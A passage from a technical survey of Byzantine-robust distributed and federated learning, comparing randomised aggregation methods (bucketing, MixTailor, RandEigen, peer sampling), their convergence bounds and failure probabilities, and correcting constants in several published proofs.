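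Bucketing's bound on the expected error holds even if the attacker sees the server's permutation before choosing the false values. Karimireddy and colleagues assume that the Byzantine workers can collude and know the state of every other worker, but don't specify whether they see the permutation. By the earlier proof, the squared error in every draw is at most κ + 1 times the clean buckets' mean squared distance from the honest average. That distance doesn't depend on the false values, so its average over permutations is the same whether the attacker chooses them before or after the draw. In the earlier example with 1,000 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, the coefficient is 0.39 in both cases. Seeing the permutation may let the attacker increase the actual error, but not above the bound.

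The bound requires the permutation to be independent of the honest vectors and of which workers are Byzantine. An attacker who knew the permutations far in advance could use them to choose which workers to take over. It might also steer the model in earlier rounds towards parameters where similar honest gradients share a bucket. In that case, only the bound that holds for every draw would apply, with a coefficient of 13.2 in the same example.

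NNM's server makes no random draw that an attacker could learn, and the bound that Allouah and colleagues prove is the same at all three levels of attacker knowledge.

### Drawing the aggregation rule at random

Ramezani-Kebrya, Tabrizian and colleagues (2022), in *MixTailor*, make the case for randomness. They start from the observation that different attacks defeat different rules. In inner-product manipulation, where the Byzantine workers send −εḡ, a small ε corrupts Krum and a large one corrupts the coordinate-wise median. If the server always uses the same rule, the attacker can always use the matching ε. MixTailor makes the rule unpredictable:

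1. The server keeps a pool of M aggregation rules.
2. The workers send their vectors.
3. The server draws one rule, each with probability 1/M, and applies it.
4. It updates the model and draws again in the next round.

The attacker may know the pool, the server's code and all the honest vectors, but not the draw.

Some invented numbers show what the server might gain. Suppose the pool contains two rules, and three attacks cause these squared errors:

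| Attack | Krum | Median | Average over a fair coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ε | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Large ε | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| A compromise | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If the server always uses the same rule, the attacker can cause an error of 9. Choosing the rule by coin toss reduces this to 5 if the attacker has only the two specialised attacks, and to 7 if it also has the compromise attack. If the attacker sees the result of the toss, the error is 9 again.

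Two other papers support *MixTailor*'s premise. *Near-Optimal Resilient Aggregation Rules for Distributed Learning* (2023) treats aggregation as a zero-sum game between server and attacker. In its example, four of 11 workers are Byzantine, and the better of two rules depends on whether these workers place their vectors among the honest ones or around them. *FedStrategist* (2025) also found no single best rule in tests with five malicious workers out of 20, but its server uses a learned policy to choose between the average, the median and Krum, instead of choosing at random. The policy's main inputs are how similar the updates are and how much they vary. Byzantine updates affect both statistics, so attackers may be able to influence the choice, which they can't do with a fair draw.

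### How many rules may fail

Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues use a version of Blanchard and colleagues' definition of Byzantine resilience in which the expectation is also taken over the random choice of aggregation rule. It mainly requires the mixture's output U to satisfy ⟨E U, g⟩ > 0, where g is the true gradient.

Suppose an attack defeats q of the M rules. Let β > 0 be the smallest inner product between g and the expected output of a rule that still works. Let λ bound the length of the defeated rules' expected outputs, and B the length of g. The working rules push the average in the right direction by at least β, and the defeated ones push it back by at most λB:

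⟨E U, g⟩ ≥ ((M − q)/M) β − (q/M) λB.

The right-hand side is positive if

M/q > 1 + λB/β.

For example, suppose the working rules return g and the defeated rules return −εg, so that λB/β equals ε. With 64 rules and ε = 0.1, the defence tolerates up to 58 defeated rules, because each failure causes only a short backward step. With ε = 10, it tolerates at most five.

The condition also excludes some pools. If one of the 64 rules is the plain average, λ is unbounded, and an attacker can send a vector so large that this rule outweighs the other 63. Late in training, as the gradient shrinks, β must shrink with it but λ need not, so the share of rules allowed to fail can approach zero.

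### Convergence

The paper claims almost sure convergence, but its theorem covers a generalised version of Krum that measures distance with pth powers instead of squares, not the mixture. The gradient converges to zero with probability 1 if the step sizes shrink suitably and, for models far from the origin, the gradients are large enough relative to an error term. That term grows with the minibatch noise and the heterogeneity, and contains the factor d^(|p − 2|/p). This factor is 1 for ordinary distance (p = 2), but about 178,000 for p = 16 and a million parameters.

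Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server*, prove a bound for a server that picks its aggregation rule at random, using rule m with probability pₘ. The average expected squared gradient is at most 15κ̄G², where κ̄ = Σ pₘκₘ, plus terms that vanish as training continues. G² must bound every honest worker's squared distance from the average gradient, not only the mean of those squared distances.

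This theorem gives no reason to mix rules, because an average of coefficients can't be smaller than the smallest one, and each κₘ assumes the worst attack on that rule. With 17 workers, one of them Byzantine, an equal mixture of the four basic rules has an average proven coefficient of 4.0, compared with 0.43 for the trimmed mean alone. Proving that mixing helps would require a bound for each combination of attack and rule, as in the table of invented numbers.

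### Testing MixTailor

Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues trained image classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) with 12 workers, two of them Byzantine. MixTailor's pool contained 16 versions each of Krum, the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Bulyan, which selects vectors and then applies a form of trimmed mean. On MNIST, MixTailor's accuracy was within about 1% of that from averaging only the honest gradients, with both ε = 0.1 and ε = 10. Under each attack, some rule in the pool did better than MixTailor, but the server couldn't identify that rule in advance.

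They also tested an adaptive attacker, who chose in every round between ε = 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 10:

| Aggregation on MNIST | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average of honest gradients only | 97.6–97.7% |
| MixTailor | 91.8–92.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 85–87% |
| Krum | 83–85% |

This attacker was weaker against MixTailor than it could have been. It drew its own rule from the pool and chose the most damaging ε for that rule, which matched the server's rule only once in 64 rounds on average. An attacker who knows the distribution would try each ε on all 64 rules and pick the most damaging on average. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues avoided this so that the attack would take about as much computation as attacking a single rule. But by their timings, one aggregation takes about 5 milliseconds on average, so trying four values on 64 rules would take about 1.3 seconds per round, or 18 hours for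 a run of 50,000 rounds. A serious attacker could manage that, and the experiment doesn't show how MixTailor would fare against one who did.

The experiments give some evidence that one attack can harm several rules. On CIFAR-10, the attack with small ε harmed Krum early in training, and the median failed under both small and large ε. With four Byzantine workers on MNIST, ε = 10 also harmed the geometric median.

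Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues argue that a common attack, one that defeats every rule in the pool, would be hard to find. They formulate the search as choosing Byzantine vectors that minimise the largest inner product, over all rules in the pool, between the aggregate and the average gradient. If the minimum is negative, every possible draw moves the model the wrong way and randomness offers no protection. This problem is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method for solving every case is known. But an attacker only needs to defeat enough rules to violate the condition on M/q, and doesn't need an exact solution to do so.

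The number of rules may also overstate the variety in the pool, because 16 versions of Krum probably share weaknesses. The choice of rules also affects accuracy. Removing all versions of Bulyan raised it by around 2%, while removing the geometric median lowered it.

If the attacker sees which rule the server has drawn, it can use the best attack on that rule every time. The expected damage is then the average of the rules' worst cases, so the server would do at least as well by always using the rule with the least damaging worst case. MixTailor therefore depends on keeping the draw secret, while the expected bound for bucketing does not.

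Zhao and colleagues also hide the pool. An attacker who knows the pool can choose the attack that does the most damage on average, while one who has to guess can do no better and will often do worse. In their experiments, with 200 workers of whom up to 10% were malicious, a hidden pool limited the damage more than a known one. However, once the pool leaks, it stays known, whereas the server can make a fresh draw in every round.

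### A randomised filter

RandEigen, the method in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025), randomises which received vectors the server discards. To save time, it first projects the vectors at random onto far fewer dimensions. It then finds the direction in which they vary most and removes each vector with a probability proportional to its distance from the mean in that direction. It repeats this until the largest variance stops changing. The attacker may know everything except the server's random numbers.

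If fewer than one in 12 workers are Byzantine, they bound the expected distance from the honest average by √20 (2n/f + 2) times the honest vectors' largest standard deviation in any direction. This factor rises from about 116 when one in 12 workers is Byzantine to about 900 when one in 100 is. The bounds for NNM and bucketing instead tighten as Byzantine workers become rarer.

The experimental results are much better than the bound. With 20 of 100 workers malicious, RandEigen reached 93.4% accuracy on MNIST under an adaptive attack called HiDRA, which reduced two earlier filters to 9.8% and 10.0%. However, Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to HiDRA exploiting two features of the earlier filters, which process the coordinates in separate chunks and stop at a fixed variance threshold. RandEigen does neither, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of random removal. It also doesn't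 show what an attack designed for RandEigen could do.

### Where the random bits come from

A trusted server can wait until all messages have arrived before it makes its random draw, so no worker can see the draw in time to adapt its message. MixTailor works this way, using a secure source of random numbers. Bucketing can too, because the server doesn't need the permutation until it has the vectors. With a random committee, the server has to draw earlier, because it must contact the members before they send anything.

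Drawing late doesn't help if the attacker can predict the result. An ordinary random-number generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Fixed seeds make experiments repeatable, and Allouah and colleagues used the seeds 1 to 5. In a real deployment, though, anyone with the code and the seed could compute every permutation in advance. Past draws can also leak. A worker that receives two successive models can calculate the aggregate as (θₜ₋₁ − θₜ)/γ. If it knows the other vectors, it can then test which rule or permutation would have produced that aggregate. The server therefore needs a generator whose past outputs don't reveal future ones.

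Randomness is harder to use against such an attacker when there is no trusted server. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (Gillespie, 2026) describes a system in which every participant collects the same signed messages and computes the aggregate itself. The results must be identical down to the last bit, so any random choice has to come from the shared data. Participants could compute the seed from a hash of the messages, a short fingerprint that changes unpredictably whenever a message changes. But the last participant to send could then calculate which seed each of its possible messages would produce, and send the message that suits it best.

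This is worse than letting the attacker see the draw, because the attacker can now influence it. If one draw in seven is bad for the server, as in the nine-worker example, an attacker who can try 20 messages has a 95% chance of finding a bad draw. Averages over fair draws no longer apply, so the server can rely only on bounds that hold for every draw. Fixing the seed before anyone sends would prevent this but would let everyone see the draw in advance. An outside source could publish a random number after the deadline, but the participants would have to trust the source and agree on when the deadline had passed.

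Gillespie solved this problem by removing the randomness. An earlier version of the system compared vectors on only 64 coordinates, chosen using a seed computed from the messages. A participant who sent its message late could search for a vector that looked ordinary on those coordinates but was harmful on the others. The subsampling also meant that the known robustness bounds for Krum no longer applied. Gillespie replaced it with multi-Krum on all coordinates, which averages the n − f − 2 vectors with the best Krum scores. In 900 attempts, the new rule never selected a vector crafted in this way. A harmful vector that looks ordinary on every coordinate can still be selected, and only multi-Krum's guarantee limits the damage it does.

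## How does randomness affect convergence?

If the server's aggregate can be wrong by a fixed amount in every round, the gradient of the honest loss stops shrinking at some level, called the error floor. The floor depends on κ, on heterogeneity and, for some algorithms, on minibatch noise. Randomness can raise or lower the floor, and it determines whether a bound holds in every run or only on average.

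### Full gradients

Allouah and colleagues' bound for full gradients and an (f, κ)-robust rule holds in every run. They prove it by tracking the loss from one round to the next. Here hₜ = ∇L_S(θₜ₋₁) is the true gradient in round t, and eₜ = Rₜ − hₜ is the error of the aggregate. The honest loss is L-smooth and the step size is 1/L.

1. Smoothness limits how much a step can raise the loss: L_S(θₜ) ≤ L_S(θₜ₋₁) + ⟨hₜ, θₜ − θₜ₋₁⟩ + (L/2)‖θₜ − θₜ₋₁‖².
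2. The server moves the model by −Rₜ/L. Substituting Rₜ = hₜ + eₜ gives L_S(θₜ) ≤ L_S(θₜ₋₁) + (‖eₜ‖² − ‖hₜ‖²)/(2L), so the loss falls whenever the true gradient is longer than the error.
3. Rearranging gives ‖hₜ‖² ≤ ‖eₜ‖² + 2L(L_S(θₜ₋₁) − L_S(θₜ)).
4. Robustness gives ‖eₜ‖² ≤ κG². In the average over T rounds, the intermediate losses cancel, which leaves

(1/T) Σ ‖hₜ‖² ≤ κG² + 2LΔ/T.

Here Δ is the initial gap, the loss of the starting model minus the lowest possible loss. The term containing Δ vanishes as T grows, but κG² remains as a floor unless G = 0.

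### Which model the server returns

At least one of the T models must have a squared gradient of at most κG² + 2LΔ/T. The server can't tell which, because it sees only the aggregates, so it returns the model whose aggregate was shortest. For this model, Allouah and colleagues state the bound 4κG² + 4LΔ/T. However, the last step of their proof treats the squared gradient of the returned model as equal to the smallest ‖Rₜ‖², although the two vectors differ by the aggregation error. The published version by Allouah and colleagues contains the same step. Allowing for the error gives

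‖∇L_S(θ̂)‖² ≤ 10κG² + 8LΔ/T.

A more careful use of the triangle inequality lowers this to 9κG² + 6LΔ/T. The order is unchanged, so NNM still achieves a floor of order (f/n)G².

An example with eleven workers shows that the constant 4 is too small. Five honest workers have the gradient θ − 1 and five have θ + 1, so the true gradient is θ, and both G² and L equal 1. The eleventh worker is Byzantine, and the server uses the median. The median's κ is exactly 1 here, because at least half of any ten of the eleven values lie at or above it and at least half lie at or below it. Training starts at θ₀ = 2.9.

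- In round 1, the Byzantine worker sends a very low value. The median is 1.9 and the model moves to 1.
- In round 2, it sends a very high value. The median is 2 and the model moves to −1.
- It then keeps alternating, so the model jumps between 1 and −1, with aggregates of 2 and −2.

The shortest aggregate is the 1.9 from round 1, so the server returns 2.9, where the squared gradient is 8.41, however long it trains. The stated bound tends to 4. Starting closer to 3 brings the squared gradient arbitrarily close to 9, so the constant 9 is the best possible.

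A server that picked one of the models at random would almost always return 1 or −1, with a squared gradient of 1. In general, a uniformly random choice has an expected squared gradient of at most κG² + 2LΔ/T. Here, randomness reduces the proven lower bound by a factor of nine, but the reduced bound holds only on average.

### Minibatch noise and momentum

With minibatches, the aggregation rule's expected squared error can reach κ(σ² + G²). Ruan and colleagues prove that training without momentum has an error floor of this order. Small steps cancel the noise's direct effect on the honest average because the noise has zero mean. But noise also increases the error the aggregation rule can make, and these errors can all point in the same direction, so small steps may not cancel them.

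They show that this floor is unavoidable for (f, κ)-robust rules in general. In their simplest case, two honest workers have the same loss, and each adds +σ or −σ to its gradient by a fair coin toss. The rule returns the average of the two vectors minus √κ times half the distance between them. Its squared error is then κ times the variance, which the definition permits. The tosses differ in half the rounds, and in those rounds the rule shifts the aggregate down by √κσ. The average shift is √κσ/2, so with shrinking step sizes the model settles where the square of the true gradient is κσ²/4.

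Worker momentum reduces the noise before it reaches the server. Allouah and colleagues bound the expected variance of the honest workers' momentum vectors by

3 × (1 − β)/(1 + β) × (1 + 1/(n − f)) σ² + 3G².

With β = 0.9, the fraction (1 − β)/(1 + β) is 1/19, and with β = 0.99 it is 1/199. The G² term remains because momentum doesn't reduce the differences between workers' data.

Momentum also has a drawback. It includes gradients from older models, so the model must change slowly enough for those gradients to remain relevant. Allouah and colleagues' proof sets 1 − β² = 24γL and, for long noisy runs, uses a step size γ of order 1/√T. Smaller steps therefore come with more momentum, and the error term from the noise shrinks to zero like 1/√T instead of staying above a fixed positive level.

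Ruan and colleagues cite an earlier proof that any method which ignores the workers' identities has an error of at least order (f/n)σ². Momentum avoids this limit because it links each worker's messages across rounds. Ruan and colleagues ran experiments on handwritten digits with 17 honest workers. When minibatches had one example and workers had similar data, robust training without momentum did much worse than plain averaging, but with momentum it did about as well. When minibatches had 64 examples and workers had very different data, momentum made almost no difference, and robust training still did worse than plain averaging.

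### The two momentum theorems

Allouah et al. and Karimireddy et al. both prove convergence with worker momentum, and their bounds have nearly the same form. The table omits one smaller term from the NNM bound. As before, c is the constant of an agnostic robust aggregator.

| | Theorem used for NNM | Theorem used for bucketing |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on aggregation | (f, κ)-robust | Expected error bounded, with constant c |
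| Floor | 36κG² | order c(f/n)G² |
| Noise term | order σ√(LΔ(κ + 1/n)/T) | order σ√(LΔ(cf/n + 1/n)/T) |
| Starting-model term | order LΔ/T | order LΔ/T |
| Quantity bounded | Squared gradient of a randomly chosen model | Average squared gradient over the rounds |
| Expectation over minibatches | yes | yes |
| Expectation over the output choice | yes | not needed |
| Expectation over permutations | no | yes |

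The two bounded quantities have the same expectation, so the choice of output makes no real difference. If f = 0, both floors become zero and the noise term becomes σ√(LΔ/(nT)), the usual rate for minibatch training, which improves as workers are added.

### Is the guarantee for NNM strictly stronger?

Allouah and colleagues claim that their result is strictly stronger because it doesn't average over bucketing's shuffle. This is right about the condition on each round. Karimireddy and colleagues' theorem also applies to NNM, but the theorem for (f, κ)-robust rules doesn't establish a floor of order (f/n)G² for bucketing. With full gradients, NNM also has a bound that holds in every run.

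That bound requires a different algorithm, though. In the minibatch theorem, the server picks its output at random, so the guarantee isn't deterministic even when σ = 0. To remove this remaining randomness, the server has to choose its output by the length of the aggregate, which raises the proven floor from κG² to 9κG².

Nor is bucketing without any guarantee for single runs. If contaminated buckets are always a minority, it has a finite coefficient for every permutation, and the proof for full gradients applies to that coefficient. For the earlier example with 1,000 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, and the geometric median, the floors with full gradients are:

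| Method | Expected squared gradient, random output | Squared gradient in every run, output chosen by norm |
|---|---|---|
| NNM | 0.41G² | 3.7G² |
| Bucketing, s = 25 | 0.39G² | 119G² |

NNM therefore has a large advantage over bucketing when the bound must hold on every run, but none when it only needs to hold on average. Bucketing also makes it riskier to output the model whose aggregate has the smallest norm. An unlucky permutation can produce an error that cancels the true gradient, which makes the aggregate's norm small and leads the server to select the model from that round.

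With minibatches, both theorems bound only an average, and "strictly stronger" doesn't mean that NNM's expected error is smaller.

### When disagreement grows with the gradient

A fixed bound G² excludes some simple problems. In least-squares regression, for example, the workers' gradients can move apart without limit as θ moves away from the solution. Ruan and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition with a second constant, B:

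(1/(n − f)) Σ ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L_S(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇L_S(θ)‖² for every θ,

with the sum running over the honest workers. G measures the disagreement that can remain where the average gradient is zero, and B measures how quickly it can grow with that gradient. Setting B = 0 gives the old condition.

For full gradients, the earlier proof needs only one change. The squared error in a round is now at most κG² + κB²‖hₜ‖². Moving the second term to the left-hand side gives

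(1 − κB²) × (1/T) Σ ‖hₜ‖² ≤ κG² + 2LΔ/T,

so the floor is κG²/(1 − κB²), provided that κB² < 1. If κB² is 1 or more, the permitted error can cancel the true gradient entirely, at any distance from the solution.

For minibatches, Ruan and colleagues prove a floor of order κ(σ² + G²)/(1 − κB²) without momentum. They report that momentum removes the σ² part and leaves order κG²/(1 − κB²), but their detailed theorem for momentum requires κB² < 1/56 and gives a floor of 56κG²/(1 − 56κB²). For the trimmed mean with 17 workers and one Byzantine, whose proven κ is 0.43, B would have to be below about 0.2. Without momentum, any κB² below 1 is allowed if the steps are small enough. The stricter condition probably comes from the method of proof, but so far the benefit of momentum is proven only when disagreement grows slowly.

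Karimireddy and colleagues consider the case G = 0, in which all honest gradients are zero wherever their average is. This can happen if the model is large enough to fit every honest worker's data at once. If B² < n/(60cf), their bound has no floor. As training approaches a model that fits all the honest data, the honest vectors come closer together, so the permitted aggregation error shrinks.

### Lower bounds for robust rules

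Ruan and colleagues also aim to show that no better analysis can lower the heterogeneity floor if it uses only (f, κ)-robustness. They again consider two honest workers and one parameter, with the losses

L₁(θ) = (μ + δ)θ²/2 + εθ and L₂(θ) = (μ − δ)θ²/2 − εθ.

The average loss is μθ²/2, so the true gradient is μθ and the best model is θ = 0. Instead of averaging equally, the rule gives the workers the fixed weights (1 − √κ)/2 and (1 + √κ)/2. Its squared error is exactly κ times the variance. Training then minimises a weighted loss and settles at a different model, where the true squared gradient is

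κε²/(1 − √κδ/μ)².

They choose δ = √3Bμ/2 and ε = G/2. With these values, the expression never exceeds 14κG², even as κB² approaches 1, so it doesn't prove the growth they claim. The claim is still correct, because δ = √κB²μ and ε² = (1 − κB²)G² also satisfy the heterogeneity condition and give exactly κG²/(1 − κB²). The full-gradient bound above therefore has the best possible constant. Similarly, their construction for noise proves a floor of order κσ², but not that this floor grows without limit as κB² approaches 1.

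These examples contain no Byzantine workers and use rules built for the purpose. They don't rule out a smaller error for a particular rule, such as the trimmed mean.

### A floor for every algorithm, random or not

As shown earlier, Karimireddy and colleagues' lower bound of order (f/n)G² also holds for randomised algorithms, so it covers bucketing and random choices of the aggregation rule. The same argument works for Allouah and colleagues' version of the example, which gives a larger constant. In this version, n − f workers have the loss ‖θ‖²/2 and the other f have ‖θ − z‖²/2, with ‖z‖² = (n − f)²G²/(f(n − 2f)). The honest workers may be the whole first group, or the other f workers plus n − 2f from the first group. In at least one case, the expected squared gradient is at least fG²/(4(n − 2f)).

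With 17 workers, this floor is 0.11G² for f = 4 and 2G² for f = 8. It also limits guarantees that hold with a stated probability. Every output has a squared gradient of at least fG²/(4(n − 2f)) in at least one of the two cases, so in one of them the squared gradient is at least this large with probability at least one half. Therefore, no algorithm can guarantee almost sure convergence to a zero gradient when G > 0 and even one worker is Byzantine.

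The bound proven for NNM matches this lower bound only up to a constant factor. In the example with 1,000 workers, the lower bound is 0.0026G², while the bound proven to hold in every run is 3.7G², more than a thousand times as large.

### Errors that average out

The proofs so far count every squared error in full, whether successive errors add up or cancel. But with small steps, the difference matters. Split the error of a round into eₜ = bₜ + νₜ, where bₜ is its average over the server's random draw, given everything that happened before, and νₜ is the rest. Then νₜ has mean zero. If its mean squared length is at most v and γ ≤ 1/L, the earlier calculation gives

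(1/T) Σ E‖hₜ‖² ≤ (1/T) Σ E‖bₜ‖² + Lγv + 2Δ/(γT).

The bias bₜ counts in full. The random part is multiplied by Lγ, so halving the step size halves its contribution.

In the nine-worker example, the long-run result depends on whether the aggregation error is constant or random. Four honest workers have the gradient θ + 1 and four have θ − 1, so the true gradient is θ. The ninth worker is Byzantine, and the server takes the median. If the median's error in round t is eₜ and the step size is γ, the update is θₜ = (1 − γ)θₜ₋₁ − γeₜ. If the error is always e, the model settles at −e for any step size. If the errors are independent with mean b and variance v, the long-run mean squared gradient is b² + γv/(2 − γ).

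As calculated earlier, the attacker can cause a constant error of almost 0.5 with NNM, while the error with buckets of three has a mean of 0.34. Its variance is 0.12. The results are:

| Pre-aggregation | Largest error in one round | Long-run mean squared gradient, γ = 0.1 | Same, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| NNM | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bucketing, s = 3 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

Bucketing does worse in a single round, but with small steps its long-run squared gradient is about half the other method's. At γ = 1, each step discards the previous model entirely, so nothing averages out and the two methods are about equal. The deterministic theorem uses this step size, since it sets γ = 1/L and L = 1 here.

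By the one-step inequality, an unlucky permutation that causes an error eₜ can raise the loss by at most γ‖eₜ‖²/2, and later rounds may undo the increase. In a neural network, though, even a temporary deviation can lead the model to a different region of parameter space, so the loss may not fully recover.

Averaging also can't remove the bias that attackers create, and this bias accounts for most of bucketing's remaining error in this example. Karimireddy and colleagues note that ALIE and inner-product manipulation both rely on such a bias. On other inputs, bucketing may have a larger bias than NNM, so the example doesn't establish a general advantage.

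### Almost sure convergence

Blanchard and colleagues' 2017 theorem is still the main almost sure result for an aggregation rule of this kind. For the gradient to converge to zero under Krum, it requires several conditions besides the limit on noise explained earlier:

- The loss is never negative and has three continuous derivatives.
- The step sizes add up to infinity but their squares have a finite sum, as with γₜ = 1/t. The model can then travel any distance, while the accumulated effect of the noise stays finite.
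- All honest vectors come from the same distribution, and their second, third and fourth moments grow no faster than the corresponding powers of ‖θ‖.
- Far from the origin, the gradient has at least some fixed length and points roughly outwards, so that descent brings the model back.

Heterogeneity violates the assumption of a common distribution. Because the lower bound applies to all algorithms, changing the proof cannot restore convergence to zero. An almost sure theorem for heterogeneous data can therefore only establish convergence to a nonzero floor.

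Allouah and colleagues call for almost sure convergence theorems with rates, because their own minibatch result bounds only an expectation. They note that almost sure rates exist for momentum methods without Byzantine workers, but leave the extension to Byzantine settings open. The more recent convergence theorems don't provide that extension. Gupta and colleagues (2025), Ruan and colleagues (2026) and Bolatov and colleagues (2026) all bound expectations, while El Mrini and colleagues (2025) combine an expectation with a stated failure probability.

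Shuffling is compatible with almost sure guarantees, although Allouah and colleagues also hope that such guarantees would preclude "unnecessary randomness". When bucketing uses full gradients and a fresh permutation in every round, the squared error has a fixed upper limit if contaminated buckets are always a minority. Given the past, its mean is at most κ̄G², where κ̄ is the coefficient for the average over permutations. A version of the law of large numbers then implies that, with probability 1, the long-run average squared error is at most κ̄G². The one-step inequality gives the same bound for the long-run average squared gradient. In the example with 1,000 workers, the average squared gradient is almost surely at most 0.39G², although the bound for a single permutation is 13.2G².

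A weaker almost sure result for minibatches without momentum follows from Ruan and colleagues' one-step inequality. If κB² < 1 and the step sizes shrink to zero but add up to infinity, the expected loss falls in proportion to the step size whenever the squared gradient exceeds the floor κ(σ² + G²)/(1 − κB²) by a fixed margin. The loss has a lower limit, so this can't continue forever, and with probability 1 the squared gradient returns to within any chosen margin of the floor infinitely often. The result gives no convergence rate, however, and the gradient may grow again between those rounds, which the server can't identify.

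## How is a guarantee with a stated failure probability obtained?

A guarantee with a stated failure probability, such as 1%, usually combines random sampling with a deterministic rule. The server, or each worker if there is no server, picks some workers at random and applies an (f, κ)-robust rule only to their vectors. The rule's bound holds with certainty in every round where the sample doesn't contain too many Byzantine workers. Only the choice of sample is random, so the proof can bound the failure probability by counting the possible samples that contain too many Byzantine workers.

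### Counting Byzantine workers in a sample

Write k for the number of vectors the rule receives and b for the number of Byzantine vectors it is set to withstand, with b < k/2. The argument has three steps:

1. If the server draws k of the n workers without replacement, the number X of Byzantine workers among them follows the hypergeometric distribution. The probability that X = i is the number of ways to choose i of the f Byzantine workers and k − i of the n − f honest ones, divided by the number of ways to choose k of all n.
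2. For b/k above f/n, a standard tail bound gives P(X ≥ b) ≤ exp(−k D(b/k, f/n)), where D(α, δ) = α ln(α/δ) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − δ)). D is zero when α = δ and grows as they move apart.
3. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. This is the union bound. Over T rounds, the chance of a bad sample is therefore at most T exp(−k D(b/k, f/n)).

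Requiring the last expression to be at most 1 − p and solving for k gives

k ≥ ln(T/(1 − p)) / D(b/k, f/n).

Under this condition, no sample in the whole run contains more than b Byzantine workers, with probability at least p.

Without such a condition, small samples fail quickly. In the earlier example with 10 Byzantine workers among 100, a sample of five has a Byzantine majority about once in 150 rounds, so only about one run in 780 gets through 1,000 rounds without one. Maric and Abbas (2026) note more generally in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* that if a bad round has any fixed positive probability and the rounds are independent, the chance of at least one approaches 1 as training continues. They warn that real rounds may be correlated, for instance when workers connect through satellites. The union bound still holds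 for correlated rounds, provided the probability used for each round is correct.

### Sampling workers from a server

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) applies this argument to federated learning, in which the server contacts a new random subset of workers in each round. Each sampled worker takes K gradient steps on its own data and sends back the total change. The server then applies a robust rule to the changes.

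The condition on k is awkward to use because b appears in it too, so they derive two simpler thresholds. With δ = f/n, a suitable b below k/2 exists if

k ≥ ⌈ln(4T/(1 − p)) / D(1/2, δ)⌉ + 2,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 20% Byzantine workers, 1,000 rounds and p = 0.99, this gives 60 workers. A direct hypergeometric calculation for 10,000 workers gives 41. The number of rounds matters little because it enters through a logarithm, and doubling the length of the run adds only about three workers to the formula's answer.

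The second threshold replaces 1/D(1/2, δ) with the larger of 1/(1/2 − δ)² and 3/δ, which gives 196 workers in the same example. It is meant to keep b/k of order f/n, so that the error floor has the best possible order. The proof shows that b/k ≤ 7δ/3 when fewer than one in eight workers are Byzantine. For larger Byzantine fractions, it shows only that b/k is below one half, which the first threshold already ensures.

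Beyond the second threshold, larger samples can lower the error floor only by a constant factor, which Allouah and colleagues call a diminishing return. In ordinary federated learning, by contrast, larger samples keep speeding up convergence.

A bare honest majority gives only a weak guarantee. By the earlier lower bound, any rule that withstands b Byzantine vectors out of k has a κ of at least b/(k − 2b). If the server samples 41 workers and allows for 20 Byzantine ones, κ is at least 20.

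It is therefore worth calculating b exactly. In one of their experiments, the server samples 26 of 150 workers in each of 500 rounds, and 15 of the 150 are Byzantine. They used the tail bound to set b = 11. Under the hypergeometric distribution, the probability that no round samples more than 9 Byzantine workers is above 99%. Setting b = 9 instead lowers the smallest possible κ from 2.75 to 1.1.

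They also looked for the sample size at which training breaks down. With 30 of 150 workers Byzantine, 500 rounds, and NNM followed by the trimmed mean, training on handwritten characters failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 workers. They present this as confirmation of a lemma proving that samples that are too small fail with more than the permitted probability. With these numbers, however, the lemma applies only to samples of up to three workers, and only if n is large enough. The first threshold is 57 workers, so the observed breakdown lies in the wide gap between the two results.

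### Sampling peers without a server

Robust Pull-based Epidemic Learning (RPEL), the method that El Mrini and colleagues propose, uses the same idea for workers, or nodes, that train without a server. Each honest node keeps its own model. In every round, it does the following:

1. Compute a minibatch gradient, add it to the node's momentum and take a step with the result.
2. Pick s other nodes uniformly at random and request their current models.
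3. Apply a robust rule to the s + 1 models, including its own, and continue from the result.

Here s is the number of peers, not the bucket size. Nodes request models instead of sending them out because Byzantine nodes could otherwise flood every honest node in every round. The Byzantine nodes may know all the honest models and which nodes have sampled which, and may send a different model to each node that requests one.

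The number of Byzantine peers an honest node samples is again hypergeometric, with s draws from the other n − 1 nodes. The union bound now covers every honest node in every round, so there are T(n − f) samples instead of T. El Mrini and colleagues call b/(s + 1) the effective adversarial fraction, where b is an upper bound on the number of Byzantine nodes in any sample. This fraction is larger than f/n because b has to cover the worst sample across all honest nodes and rounds.

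Their Lemma 4.1 guarantees a suitable b below (s + 1)/2, with probability at least p, if

s ≥ ⌈max{1/(1/2 − f/n)², 3/(f/n)} × ln(4T(n − f)/(1 − p))⌉ + 2.

Suppose again that 20% of the nodes are Byzantine, T = 1,000 and p = 0.99. The maximum is then 15. For 10,000 nodes, the logarithm is ln(3.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 21.9, so each node needs 331 peers. For 100 nodes, it is ln(3.2 × 10⁷) ≈ 17.3, so each node needs 262 peers, but only 99 exist. A node in the smaller network can contact all the others, which makes the count of Byzantine peers certain but saves no communication.

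A direct calculation gives much smaller numbers. With 76 peers, a node aggregates 77 models and can withstand 38 Byzantine ones. The chance of drawing 39 or more is about one in a billion, and multiplying by 8 million samples gives a total failure probability of about 0.8%. The following table compares the results for 20% Byzantine workers, 1,000 rounds and p = 0.99:

| Setting | Samples in the run | Size from the published formula | Size from a direct calculation |
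|---|---|---|---|
| Server, 10,000 workers | 1,000 | 60 | 41 |
| RPEL, 100 nodes | 80,000 | 262 | 32 |
| RPEL, 10,000 nodes | 8 million | 331 | 76 |

The peer counts in the last column ensure only an honest majority. With the 331 peers given by the formula, a node can set b to 112, or 34% of the models it aggregates. The smallest possible κ is then about 1, compared with 38 for 76 peers.

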